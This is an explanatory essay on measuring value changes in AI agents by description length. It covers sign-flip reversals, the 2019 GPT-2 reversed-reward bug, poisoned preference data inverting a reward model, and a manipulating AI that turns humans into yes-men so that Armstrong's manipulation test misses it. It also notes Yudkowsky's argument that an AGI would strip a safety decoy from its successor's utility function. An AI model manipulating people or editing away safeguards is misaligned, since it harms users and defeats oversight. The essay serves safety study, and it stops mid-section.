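# How much information it takes to change an agent's values, and what that says about the stability of its goals

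## What it means to measure a change of values in bits

In decision theory and much of the writing on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions by combining beliefs about the world with values over outcomes. Its beliefs give a probability to each possible outcome of each action. Its values take the form of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities. To judge whether an agent's goals will last, it helps to know how much would have to change for it to want something else. One way to measure this is the length, in bits, of the shortest instruction that would turn the agent into one with different values.

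A bit is one halving of the possibilities. One yes-or-no answer can cut sixteen candidates to eight, and four answers can leave just one, so picking one candidate out of sixteen takes four bits. In the LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, johnswentworth (2021) treats the pursuit of any goal as this kind of narrowing. The amount of narrowing can be less than one bit. In a comment on the post, localdeity gives the example of someone who likes three-quarters of the 2^100 possible states of a small world and needs to narrow them by only 0.42 bits to be content.

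### The length of a description

Counting halvings works when there is already a list of candidates. For a single object x without such a list, the standard measure is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). A row of ten thousand ones has a low K because the program only has to print "1" ten thousand times, and the number ten thousand takes about 14 bits to write. The first million digits of π look patternless, but their K is also low because a short program can compute them.

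A string of coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs to produce every string. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so the share of n-bit strings that some program can shorten by more than k bits is below 2^−k. After a million tosses, the chance that any program prints the result with a saving of more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

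The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. It can be far smaller than K(x). Take a random million-bit string and its complement, which has a 0 wherever the original has a 1 and a 1 wherever it has a 0. Each has a K of about a million bits, but producing one from the other takes only a few bits, because the program just flips every bit. The program would hardly be longer for a billion-bit string. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a photograph and its negative, which look alike even though they differ as much as two pictures can when compared point by point.

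A program that turns z into y, followed by one that turns y into x, is itself a program that turns z into x. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* notes that the conditional length K(x|z) is therefore at most K(x|y) plus K(y|z). Two changes that each need only a short instruction thus combine into a change that also needs only a short one, although undoing a short change may take a long instruction.

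### From strings to agents

An agent that runs on a computer is a string too, so K(b|a) gives the length of the instruction that turns agent a into exactly agent b. For a change of values that is nearly always too strict. Many different agents would count as having the new values. johnswentworth points out that a utility function multiplied by 0.00001 still represents the same preferences, so a single set of preferences already has endlessly many utility functions, and any of these could sit in agents that differ in their memories or their spelling. What matters is the cheapest way to land anywhere among them. Call that collection the target set, T. The length of the change is then

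L(a → T) = min { K(b|a) : b in T },

the number of bits in the shortest program that, given the present agent, outputs some agent in T. *Algorithmic Problem Complexity* (2008) works with the general form of this idea, the least information an algorithm needs to produce any x with a stated property, and gets the ordinary K back when only one x has the property.

A target set can be tiny and still take few bits to reach. The string of a million ones is one of 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, so a random draw would hit it with probability 2^-1,000,000, but a very short program prints it. Rarity, measured in bits, roughly equals description length for typical random strings, but the two differ when the target set has a simple member.

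The number of bits depends on three choices, and a figure quoted without them means little. One is what counts as success. If T contains every agent that no longer wants what a wanted, it includes the agent that does nothing, and the shortest change is "delete everything". People who ask about a change of values usually mean an agent that keeps its beliefs and its skill at planning but uses them for different ends, so the definition of T has to require this. It also has to specify how closely the new aims must match the intended ones, and over what range of situations. Making any of these requirements stricter can only lengthen the change.

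The measure also depends on what the program may read without it counting toward the program's length. The definition above lets it read the whole present agent. If it could also read a file containing the finished new agent, it would need only an instruction to copy that file, so its length would be almost zero regardless of what the agent was like. Less extreme cases are harder to judge, such as letting the program read the agent's training data or a written record of somebody else's wishes.

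The remaining choice is the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why its effect is limited. If a Java program prints x, combining it with a LISP program that translates Java gives a LISP program that prints x. K in LISP therefore exceeds K in Java by at most the length of the translator, for every x, and the same holds in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates it with a single constant that bounds the difference between K in LISP and K in Python for every x.

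The constant that bounds how much complexity can differ between two languages matters little if it is a few thousand bits and the object is a million bits long, but it is far larger than a change of ten bits. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) states that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. Grünwald and Vitányi write that the theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer, and that a statement of the form K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". For example, suppose we add a rule to any language so that the one-bit program "1" performs a particular edit chosen in advance, and a leading "0" means "run the rest as usual". That edit now has a length of one bit, every other program is one bit longer, and the language can still express everything it could before.

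Experimenters face a milder form of the same problem. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. They used a Python interpreter as their machine and counted every Python library as part of it. They noted that anyone could abuse this rule by putting a whole program into a library. They did not do so, and their scripts still came to between 2,080 and 8,376 bits before any data or trained numbers. When someone argues that a change takes "a few bits", the safest reading is that a line or so of code in any ordinary language would make it. There is probably no answer to whether one such change is ten bits shorter than another.

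### What an explicit edit proves

We cannot always find the length of a change by trying every program in order of length and stopping at the first that works. Some programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which, so the search may get stuck on a program shorter than the best one found so far.

No program can compute K for every string. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives the proof, which is roughly as follows. Suppose such a program existed. Then someone could write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K is at least a billion. The second program consists of the first program, a loop and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write. It is far shorter than a billion bits (if the first program is huge, a larger number can replace the billion), yet it prints a string that no program under a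 billion bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. The length of a change cannot be computed in general either, because K(x) is the special case in which the program has no input and T has one member.

One can, however, approximate K from above. One runs every program up to some length for a fixed number of steps, notes the shortest that has printed the target, then allows more steps and repeats. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when it has. Grünwald and Vitányi describe this with a line from the information theorists Barron and Cover, "You know, but you do not know you know". When the target is a set T, one also needs a test for whether a given output belongs to T, and where T means "agents with these values", that test may well be the harder part.

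*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that an explicit program establishes an upper bound, but that nobody can in general certify it as the shortest. A working edit of 200 bits proves that the shortest edit to an agent's values is at most 200 bits long on that machine. If the best edit found after years of searching is a megabyte long, the search has proved only that the shortest is at most a megabyte. Claims that an agent's values are far from any alternative, in this sense, therefore rest on the failure to find a shorter edit.

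One partial remedy is the counting argument, which gives lower bounds for objects drawn at random, with a small, known chance of error. Another is to compress the object with an ordinary file compressor such as gzip and use the compressed size as an estimate of K. Vitányi defends this on the assumption that natural data contain no hidden constructions like the digits of π. That assumption is much less clearly true of a trained network's weights than of text or photographs, because the weights are the output of a training program run on data.

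### Four quantities that come apart

The size of a change can mean several things. It can be the length of a description of the new values alone, written without access to the agent, or the length of a description of the change given the agent, as defined above. It can also be the number of parameters an edit alters, where parameters are the stored numbers that determine what the agent does, or the amount of computation, data or trials needed to find the edit. Any two of these measures can differ, and a toy agent illustrates most of the ways. The agent faces a million possible outcomes and keeps its values in a table with one entry for each, 1 for liked and 0 for disliked, with every entry set by a coin toss.

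If an editor swaps all the entries, the new values alone take about a million bits to describe, but the change takes only a few bits given the agent. In this toy example, the change can be much shorter than the description of the new values but not much longer, because an editor can always send the whole new table and say where it goes. If an agent has no separate table, the change might be long even when the new values are short to describe, because the program that makes the change has to rework whatever the old values had shaped.

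The same swap shows that a change can be short even when it alters many parameters, since it alters a million of them. This is also true of real networks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider a language model with 3 × 10^9 parameters that is fine-tuned (trained further on a comparatively small dataset) on school mathematics problems. Even at one bit per parameter, recording how fine-tuning changed the network takes 3 × 10^9 bits, while the dataset takes 3 × 10^7 bits. A program that contains the data and repeats the training is therefore about a hundred times shorter than a list of the changes.

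If the toy agent is instead made to like the odd-numbered outcomes and dislike the even-numbered ones, its new values take very few bits to describe, but about half a million table entries have to change. If every entry is set by a new coin toss, the new values take a million bits to describe, but finding them requires no search because any result will do.

localdeity pressed a similar point against johnswentworth. A person who types 100 digits of their own choosing has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 10^100, about 332 bits. A person who raises their net worth to a trillion dollars has narrowed them, counting in whole dollars, by a factor of only 10^12, about 40 bits, and has done something enormously harder. To a companion example about lifting rocks onto shelves, johnswentworth replied that effort matters because it uses up energy that could have narrowed things elsewhere, so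 that a full account would show it as bits after all. Perhaps so, but such an account takes in the rest of the world, and the length of an instruction does not.

A short change can still take a long search to find. Suppose the toy agent has an encrypted file that records another person's likes and dislikes, and the target set is the agents that serve that person. For someone who has the 256-bit key, the instruction is the key plus a line of code that decrypts the file and replaces the table with its contents. Someone without the key may need up to 2^256 attempts to find it. The program "try every key until one opens the file" is probably shorter than the key, and it also counts as a valid change, because the definition sets no limit on running time. Bennett and colleagues stress that their own results ignore computing time, so those results do not conflict with the idea of one-way functions,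 which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert.

Even a change to a few parameters can be hard to find. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, brought a language model of 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This changed a skill rather than values, and the 26 bytes exclude the code that fits the numbers into the network. Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2^208 possible settings, too many to find a good one by guessing. To succeed with so few parameters, the team needed reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training rewards its successes. Training on worked examples instead required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

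## Short changes: reversing a utility function or pointing it at someone else's aims

An agent that already holds a record of another person's wishes is easy to redirect, because whoever changes its values only has to refer to that record. Capable agents probably hold many such records, since predicting what people will do usually takes some model of what they want. This suggests that a very short instruction could make such an agent serve somebody else.

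### The argument

The argument assumes that the agent keeps its values in one identifiable place. *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* describes the standard picture, in which a system searches for the actions it predicts will lead to the world that a "utility function box" scores highest. An editor could replace the contents of the box and leave everything else alone. The same essay points out that humans have no clear component like this, and it is an open question whether trained networks do.

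The argument also assumes that the agent represents other agents' aims in a form that could go into the box. An agent might predict a shopkeeper very well using many habits and associations, without having a list of what the shopkeeper wants. The instruction would then also have to convert those habits and associations into such a list.

Finally, the planner, the part that picks actions, has to work equally well with whatever the box contains. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that purely maximises one utility function, u, until a certain transition, and another, v, after it. This agent gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch, at least for the kinds of update that its programmers set it to accept. Other agents might well resist, which would affect whether an edit happens but not how many bits it takes to write.

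If all this holds, an instruction that makes agent a serve another agent needs some fixed code to copy one set of aims over another, plus enough bits to pick out the beneficiary:

L(a → T) ≤ c + log₂ N,

where T is the set of agents that serve the chosen beneficiary, c is the length of the fixed code and N is the number of agents that a models. Doubling the number of modelled agents adds one bit. Picking out one person among eight billion takes 33.

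### Counting the bits in a toy agent

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 possible outcomes and gives each a score from 0 to 255. Each score takes 8 bits, so the whole value table takes 8,000 bits. The agent also models 1,024 other agents, with a full table of scores for each, so naming one of them takes 10 bits. Editors write instructions in a language with 256 basic operations, so naming an operation takes 8 bits.

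An editor can reverse the agent's values with three operations: "apply the next operation to every score", "subtract it from 255" and "stop". Together they take 24 bits, and the outcome the agent liked best becomes the one it likes least.

To make the agent serve agent number 612, the editor writes "read an agent's number", the number itself, "fetch that agent's scores", "write them into the value table" and "stop". The four operations and the 10-bit number take 42 bits. To make the agent obey whoever is speaking, the editor writes "do the following before every decision", "find the number of whoever is speaking", "fetch that agent's scores", "write them into the value table" and "stop". These five operations take 40 bits and don't specify a particular agent.

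An arbitrary new table has no such shortcut, so the editor has to supply all 8,000 bits, along with instructions to read them, write them into the value table and stop.

| Change | Bits if the agent models others' aims | Bits if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse every score | 24 | 24 |
| Serve one named agent | 42 | 8,024 |
| Obey whoever speaks | 40 | 32, plus a program that works out a speaker's aims |
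| Install an arbitrary table | 8,024 | 8,024 |

The difference between 40 and 42 bits isn't meaningful, since another choice of operations could reverse it. The gap between 42 and 8,024 bits is much more robust because, by the counting argument, almost every table is about 8,000 bits away whatever the operations are. The few tables that a short change can produce are ones the agent can build from what it already has, such as its own scores reversed, the scores of someone it knows, or a score of 255 for everything.

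The instruction to serve agent 612 is short only because the agent already stores about 8.2 million bits on what other agents want. The agent also adopts 612's aims as it models them, including any mistakes. If the model gets 50 of the 1,000 scores wrong and the target set requires all of them to be right, each correction takes up to 18 bits (10 to identify the outcome and 8 to give the correct score), for a total of up to 900 bits.

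### Fanatics and yes-men

If an agent obeys whoever speaks to it, nothing in the agent shows who changed it. Stuart Armstrong encountered this problem in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, where an AI edits a human. The AI's task is to satisfy human preferences, but it can alter those preferences through drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. In the crude version of the task, the AI gets credit under any utility function that the human agrees to, so it has an incentive to make the human agree to whichever function it can score highest on.

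Armstrong considered testing for manipulation by checking how much the human's final values depend on the details of the AI's goal. Suppose the AI can reach a score of 10 on utility function u and 8 on utility function v, so it would rather turn the human into a fanatic for u. Doubling every score on v, so that the AI can reach 16, makes no difference to an AI that cannot influence the human, because it just serves whichever function the human already has. But an AI that can influence the human would now rather create a fanatic for v. It is a sign of manipulation if the human's final values depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

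But the AI can also make the human a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is equally useful to the AI before and after the doubling, so the human ends up the same either way and the test doesn't detect the manipulation.

Making the toy agent a fanatic for an arbitrary u requires installing an 8,000-bit table that records what the manipulator wanted. The 40-bit instruction that makes it a yes-man contains no information about the manipulator's aims. Armstrong's test checks whether the changed agent contains such information, and the yes-man has none until the manipulator tells it what to do.

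### When the agent does not model other agents

If the agent has no models of others, an editor who wants it to serve a particular person has to send either that person's whole table or a program that works out people's aims from a record of what they do. If the program is m bits long and replaces the 8-bit "fetch" operation, serving one named person takes 34 + m bits. The program would probably be longer than a table of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), but it could be much shorter than a table of a billion bits.

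A program meant to pursue a person's aims cannot infer them from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) model a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). They show that even complete knowledge of the person's policy does not determine the reward function. Someone who always takes an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and plan well, or may want to get wet and plan as badly as possible.

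The reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed planner with the reversed reward produces the same behaviour as the original pair. Turning one pair into the other takes only two minus signs, so the two have nearly the same description length in any reasonable language. Occam's razor, which favours the simplest pair that fits, therefore gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

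Mindermann and Armstrong find other simple pairs that fit equally well. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that follows the person's policy whatever the reward is. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Anyone who has the policy can build either pair in a few operations. They conjecture that the pair most people would call correct is considerably longer, because it has to record every human bias and its strength. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

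The main reply is that a pair can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. If people act by planning for rewards, the shortest program for their behaviour contains the correct planner and reward. The rival pairs are built from the behaviour, so they would contain that program and a little more. A search through programs from shortest to longest would therefore reach the correct pair first.

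This reply seems fair, since Mindermann and Armstrong argue for their conjecture without proving it. But it is much weaker against the reversed pair, which is only two minus signs longer, and even that difference depends on the language. If a language's basic planner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, the reversed pair could be shorter.

A program that infers people's aims therefore needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, for example that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. This assumption may take very few bits to state, although it does not rule out every bad pair. If the assumption were reversed, the agent would work against the person it was supposed to serve.

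### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

A short reversal is most worrying in an agent whose values are right. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, argues that the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks) should be far from any design that would cause a hyperexistential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is a future worse than one where an AI quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips.

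Let V be a utility function that captures exactly what humans value. An AGI that maximises V violates the principle, because a small change would turn it into one that maximises −V. Most simple goals would lead an AGI to kill everyone as a side effect, but an AGI that maximises −V would try to bring about whatever people hate most. An AGI with V also knows which outcome it considers worst, and the most effective threat an extortionist could make against it is to cause that outcome.

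One apparent fix is to add a decoy. The designers give the AGI the utility function U = V + W, where W makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome, such as a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If an error reverses U, the AGI fills the universe with copies of that piece of paper.

Yudkowsky argues that this would not work, because the AGI would leave W out of its successor's utility function. The string is so odd that it would probably never appear unless something singled it out, and only W does that. An AGI that wants the string never to appear can therefore make it less likely by removing W. The designers might instead choose an event that nobody cares about but that would happen now and then anyway, so that removing W would not prevent it. They would also have to weight W so that the AGI spent only a little effort on avoiding the event.

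Even a decoy that lasted would add little distance. In the toy agent, an instruction to reverse every score except the decoy's is about 18 bits longer than one to reverse them all. An error in the code that computes V, before the agent adds W, would bypass the decoy with no extra bits.

Yudkowsky's preferred solution for early AGI is never to represent the worst outcomes. The AGI would avoid large effects on the world unless its operators approved them. If it learned from examples labelled by people, they would label both death and anything worse as just "bad". Reversing its values might then make it seek bad outcomes, but would not point it towards the worst of them.

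Suppose 100 of the toy agent's 1,000 outcomes share the label "bad". Picking out the worst one takes only 7 more bits, because the agent has a numbered list of outcomes. Real outcomes come without a list, so an instruction would have to describe what people find unbearable, which could take far more bits. But an agent that models people well already has that description among its beliefs. In the toy language, "fetch agent 612's scores, reverse them and use them" takes 58 bits. The proposal therefore seems to need an agent that has vague values of its own and also knows little about what people want. Arbital partly accepts this, since it advises against building an early AGI that tries to learn human values in general.

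A commenter on the page doubts that anyone can learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since values are mostly comparisons. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, one has to compare it with being in pain. Another commenter objects that even if the proposal worked as intended, an AGI that sees nothing as worse than death would be indifferent between human extinction and something worse, and would not help a severely ill person who begged to die.

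### The reversed reward of 2019

A reversal of this kind has happened by accident in a real system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages of text in a style that people liked. Human labellers repeatedly picked the best of four continuations. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores text, and then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 produce text with high scores.

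Training on these scores alone tends to produce gibberish that happens to score well, so the team added a penalty. The quantity that training maximised was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where x is the opening passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the model in training, π, is to write y with how likely the original model, ρ, is to write it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, which on average keeps the trained model close to ordinary English.

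While tidying their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because reversing all of R turns the penalty into a bonus for straying from English. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty still worked as intended. The model therefore kept writing fluent English while being trained to get the lowest scores. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The team were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output" and suggest that labellers should have had a way to stop the run.

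The episode supports the commenter who said that learning what people value also reveals what they disvalue. The labellers chose only the best of four continuations. But the reward model's training formula depends only on the differences between scores, so each choice that raised one continuation's score lowered the other three relative to it. The resulting model could therefore be used to identify the worst text as well as the best.

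The bug is weaker evidence about changing a finished agent, because it altered what training rewarded, and training then had to reshape the model over runs of 2 million attempts. The instruction was short for an editor who could use the reward model and rerun the training. Nobody tried to make the same change directly to the trained model's parameters.

People disagree about how worrying the episode is. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* is an online discussion that began with OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*. One participant considered an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the reverse of the intended objective. They put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million. They had made this mistake many times, and the system usually failed to learn anything.

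The same participant made an exception for a system that is already very capable when programmers insert an explicit goal, which it then takes literally. They seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way. But the argument for short changes assumes this kind of agent, so the risk of reversal depends largely on whether the argument's premises hold. Another participant replied that the bug had already happened at least once, at a major company, and that more care in future might make it only about ten times less likely.

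### Whether short changes are likely changes

How likely a change is depends on what causes it. If faults were programs written at random, one bit at a time, a 24-bit change would be far more likely than an 8,024-bit one. A particular 24-bit program would turn up about once in 17 million tries, and a particular 8,024-bit program would essentially never turn up. Weighting each possibility by 2 to the power of minus its description length in this way gives what theorists call the universal prior. Real faults have other causes, and each cause makes different changes likely, so a shorter change isn't necessarily more likely than a longer one.

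Suppose stray radiation flips bits in the toy agent's memory. Subtracting a score from 255 flips all 8 of its bits, so reversing the table means flipping all 8,000. If each bit independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a given period, the chance of a full reversal is 10^−72,000, while the chance that at least one score changes is about 8 in a million. If the designers add a single stored bit that determines whether the planner maximises or minimises the score, the chance of a full reversal rises to about one in a billion. The shortest instruction for reversing the agent is a few operations long in both designs, so its length does not distinguish the safe design from the risky one.

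Machine learning code minimises some quantities (losses) and maximises others (rewards), and programmers easily mix up the signs. Reversals are therefore more common in code than they would be if errors were random bit flips, like those radiation causes. This has more to do with how people write the code than with how many bits a reversal changes.

Faults in human feedback are usually scattered wrong labels, which take a long description, and rarely a reversal of every label, which takes a short one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes reversed labels as ubiquitous in human feedback and models the chance of a reversal as depending on the example. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to look for labels that seemed to be reversed, and flagged 25% of the labels in a dataset of conversations and 20% in a dataset of summaries. If the errors follow no pattern, recording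 which 250 labels in every 1,000 are wrong takes about 800 bits, whereas reversing all the labels takes a few operations, however many labels there are.

Scattered label errors are also much less harmful, making training less effective without reversing it. *RLTHF* trained language models on the original labels and on the corrected ones, and compared each with its starting model. With the original labels, the trained model still won 51.0% of comparisons on conversations and 59.4% on summaries. Correcting the labels raised these figures to 55.7% and 60.2%.

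However, training on a narrow set of preferences can sometimes cause a broad reversal. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one domain, with the harmful answer preferred, inverted its preferences in seven domains that were not in the data. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of preferences pushed the representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, but only the harmful data then moved the harmful answers to the side that gets a positive score. Training produced the simpler change in this case, since a general reversal is simpler to describe than one limited to a single domain. The mechanism depends on how this network represents answers, though, and it is unclear whether other networks would behave the same way.

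Deliberate manipulators choose changes that serve them. A fanatic for u is useful only to people who want u, but a yes-man is useful to anyone who expects to be able to speak to it. If parties with different aims are trying to influence the same agent, a yes-man could satisfy many of them, so their efforts would add up. This would still be true if making a yes-man took more bits than making a fanatic.

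## Complex values are not thereby protected, and small errors are not thereby harmless

Even if human values take millions or billions of bits to describe, an agent with those values could still be easy to change, and a change of only a few bits could still do a lot of damage.

### How long a description human values need

LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* describes the complexity thesis, that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules cannot sum them up. It also describes the fragility thesis, that losing even a small part of the rules that make up those values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. Similarly, dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to the friend. A future with every human value except novelty, for example, might consist of people replaying one optimal experience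 forever.

The main evidence that human values are complex is that people seem to want many things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and ends with "etc." A list of forty words takes only about 2,000 bits, but the reader must already know what beauty and love are. Otherwise, the description has to include those concepts too.

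The size of the genome puts a rough upper limit on the information in the inborn part of human values. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, which comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, for the whole body. This counts the cell that reads the genome as part of the reference machine. The inborn part of values is probably far smaller. Genes can wire a reaction to something the eyes detect, but it is much less clear how they could wire one to the idea of death, which each brain learns for itself and may store in a different place from other brains. One estimate puts the brain's inborn reward system at thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 5,000 lines would be 1.6 million bits.

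The ceiling does not apply to the values people learn. Identical twins who grow up in different countries can want quite different things, and their shared genome cannot explain the difference. A simple reward system can produce complicated values from a lifetime of complicated experience, just as a short training program can produce a network that takes gigabytes to store. With unlimited computing time, a short program might simulate the universe and find a given person in it, but it would still have to specify where and when to look.

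Some people argue that values must pass through a narrow bottleneck, because otherwise nobody could learn them from behaviour. One of them calculated that learning values with many independent dimensions would take at least 20 billion examples of behaviour, and that a bottleneck of few dimensions would cut that number by a factor of about 200. But the calculation used a formula for how many examples are enough, so it does not prove that fewer would fail.

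Even if the bottleneck exists, values with few dimensions can still take many bits to specify. A single number can record how good an outcome is, but the program that computes it may be enormous. Some language models seem to have a single internal direction that tracks good and bad, and a critic of the bottleneck argument compared this to having a single direction for elephants. Nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number. The direction works only together with everything else the model has learned. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each, the upper limit on the size of its representation of goodness is therefore 64 billion bits. The true figure is presumably much lower, since the model also stores a great deal else.

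An online exchange in 2010 shows how much the length of a description of human values depends on what information is already available. One participant thought that a fairly short message could approximate human values, since nobody cares much whether Jim prefers strawberry jam to raspberry. Another replied that an approximation should come within about 10 bits of the right answer, which leaves 1,024 equally likely candidates, and that the proposed rule of thumb was probably 500 bits away. The first participant then argued that the machine would live in the same world as people, so the message didn't need to describe that world. The reply was that this helps with a second person's values once the machine has stored the first person's, but does not help with the first.

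Both could be right. If V₁ and V₂ are two people's values, K(V₁) can be huge while K(V₂|V₁) is small, because people's values have a lot in common. The length of a change is a conditional quantity, like K(V₂|V₁).

### The cost of communicating values

Two recent theorems give lower bounds on how much people would have to communicate in order to align an AI with complex values. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, who have M objectives. Each objective gives every state of some task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and information, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their expectations for every objective differ by at most ε. In the worst case, any method of doing this takes at least on the order of

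M N² log(1/ε)

bits, however rational the agents are and however much they can compute. With 1,000 objectives, 10 agents and an ε of one in a thousand, this comes to about a million bits, times a constant that the theorem leaves open.

The bound is higher for agents who shift their beliefs only a little with each bit they receive, and who first reach common starting beliefs by a particular standard procedure. They need on the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart their beliefs began. If D is a million and ν is 0.1, the million bits become ten billion. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should instead agree on a small set of values for AI systems.

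These bounds hold for specially constructed objectives and starting beliefs, so ordinary cases could require much less information. The agents also all use the same scoring functions and disagree only about how high the scores will be. The theorem is therefore more about reconciling beliefs than about giving values to an agent that lacks them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, look more directly at installing values. A designer has a true reward function r*, which scores outcomes, and gives the agent an approximation, r̂. The agent knows its environment perfectly and brings about whatever r̂ scores highest. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is higher than what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve but no higher than what an agent acting at random would. If the agent is to meet the threshold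 on average, r̂ must carry at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/v) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about r*. Here t is the threshold and v is slightly above the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal. For each outcome, one can work out the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these chances.

Suppose t is 0.5 and v is 0.001. The bracket comes to about 4 bits, roughly the information needed to pick out something safe. But the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the reward function has to cover a great many contingencies. If p is one in a billion, the total is 4 billion bits.

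The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so nothing the agent learns about one outcome helps it judge another. Human values are not like this, since someone who dislikes one kind of pain usually dislikes similar kinds. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes in the same group share a reward, and argue that the multiplier 1/p could still be in the millions or billions. That version still assumes that the agent cannot generalise from one group to another, so it is unclear how many bits real values would need.

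### Why complex values can be easy to lose

Removing human values may not take billions of bits, even if installing them does. The bound from Marklund and colleagues is the minimum information about r* that a safe reward function must contain, but an unsafe one can contain just as much. The reversed reward −r*, for instance, carries as much information about r* as r* itself.

Suppose an agent keeps its values V in a replaceable table, and an editor wants to install different values, V′. As with the toy agent's table, the editor can always write out the new values in full, so

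K(V′|V) ≤ K(V′) + c,

where c is a small constant. K(V) does not appear on the right-hand side. If the new values are simple, the change is short however complex the old values were. For the change back, the corresponding bound is

K(V|V′) ≥ K(V) − K(V′) − a small term,

because anyone who could describe V′ briefly and then get from V′ to V briefly would have a brief description of V.

Suppose V takes a billion bits to describe and V′, making as many paperclips as possible, takes a thousand. An editor can replace V with V′ using about a thousand bits. Restoring V takes nearly a billion, unless the agent still has a record of V somewhere, perhaps among its beliefs about people. A long description therefore makes values hard to arrive at and hard to recover, but doesn't protect them from being lost. It supports the LessWrong claim that a random AGI is very unlikely to have human values, because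 that claim is about arriving at them.

Complex values do not have fewer alternatives nearby, either. The counting argument shows that fewer than 2^(m+1) agents can lie within m bits of any agent, whether it values one thing or ten thousand.

Redundancy protects against some faults but adds almost nothing to description length. An agent could keep three copies of its value table and use the majority value for each entry, so that a single corrupted entry would have no effect. The description length would barely rise, because a short program can make the copies. For the same reason, an instruction that edited all three copies would be only slightly longer than one that edited a single table.

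### One wrong score

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent that agrees with people about almost everything can still do significant harm through its remaining errors. In the paper's scenario, researchers train a powerful agent and deploy it only if its values are close enough to human ones. The human value function f and the agent's value function g each assign a score to every state of the world.

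An optimizer, as they define it, takes the agent's value function g, a starting probability for each state and a number k for the agent's power, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities don't change. As k rises, the average of g never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results so they add up to one.

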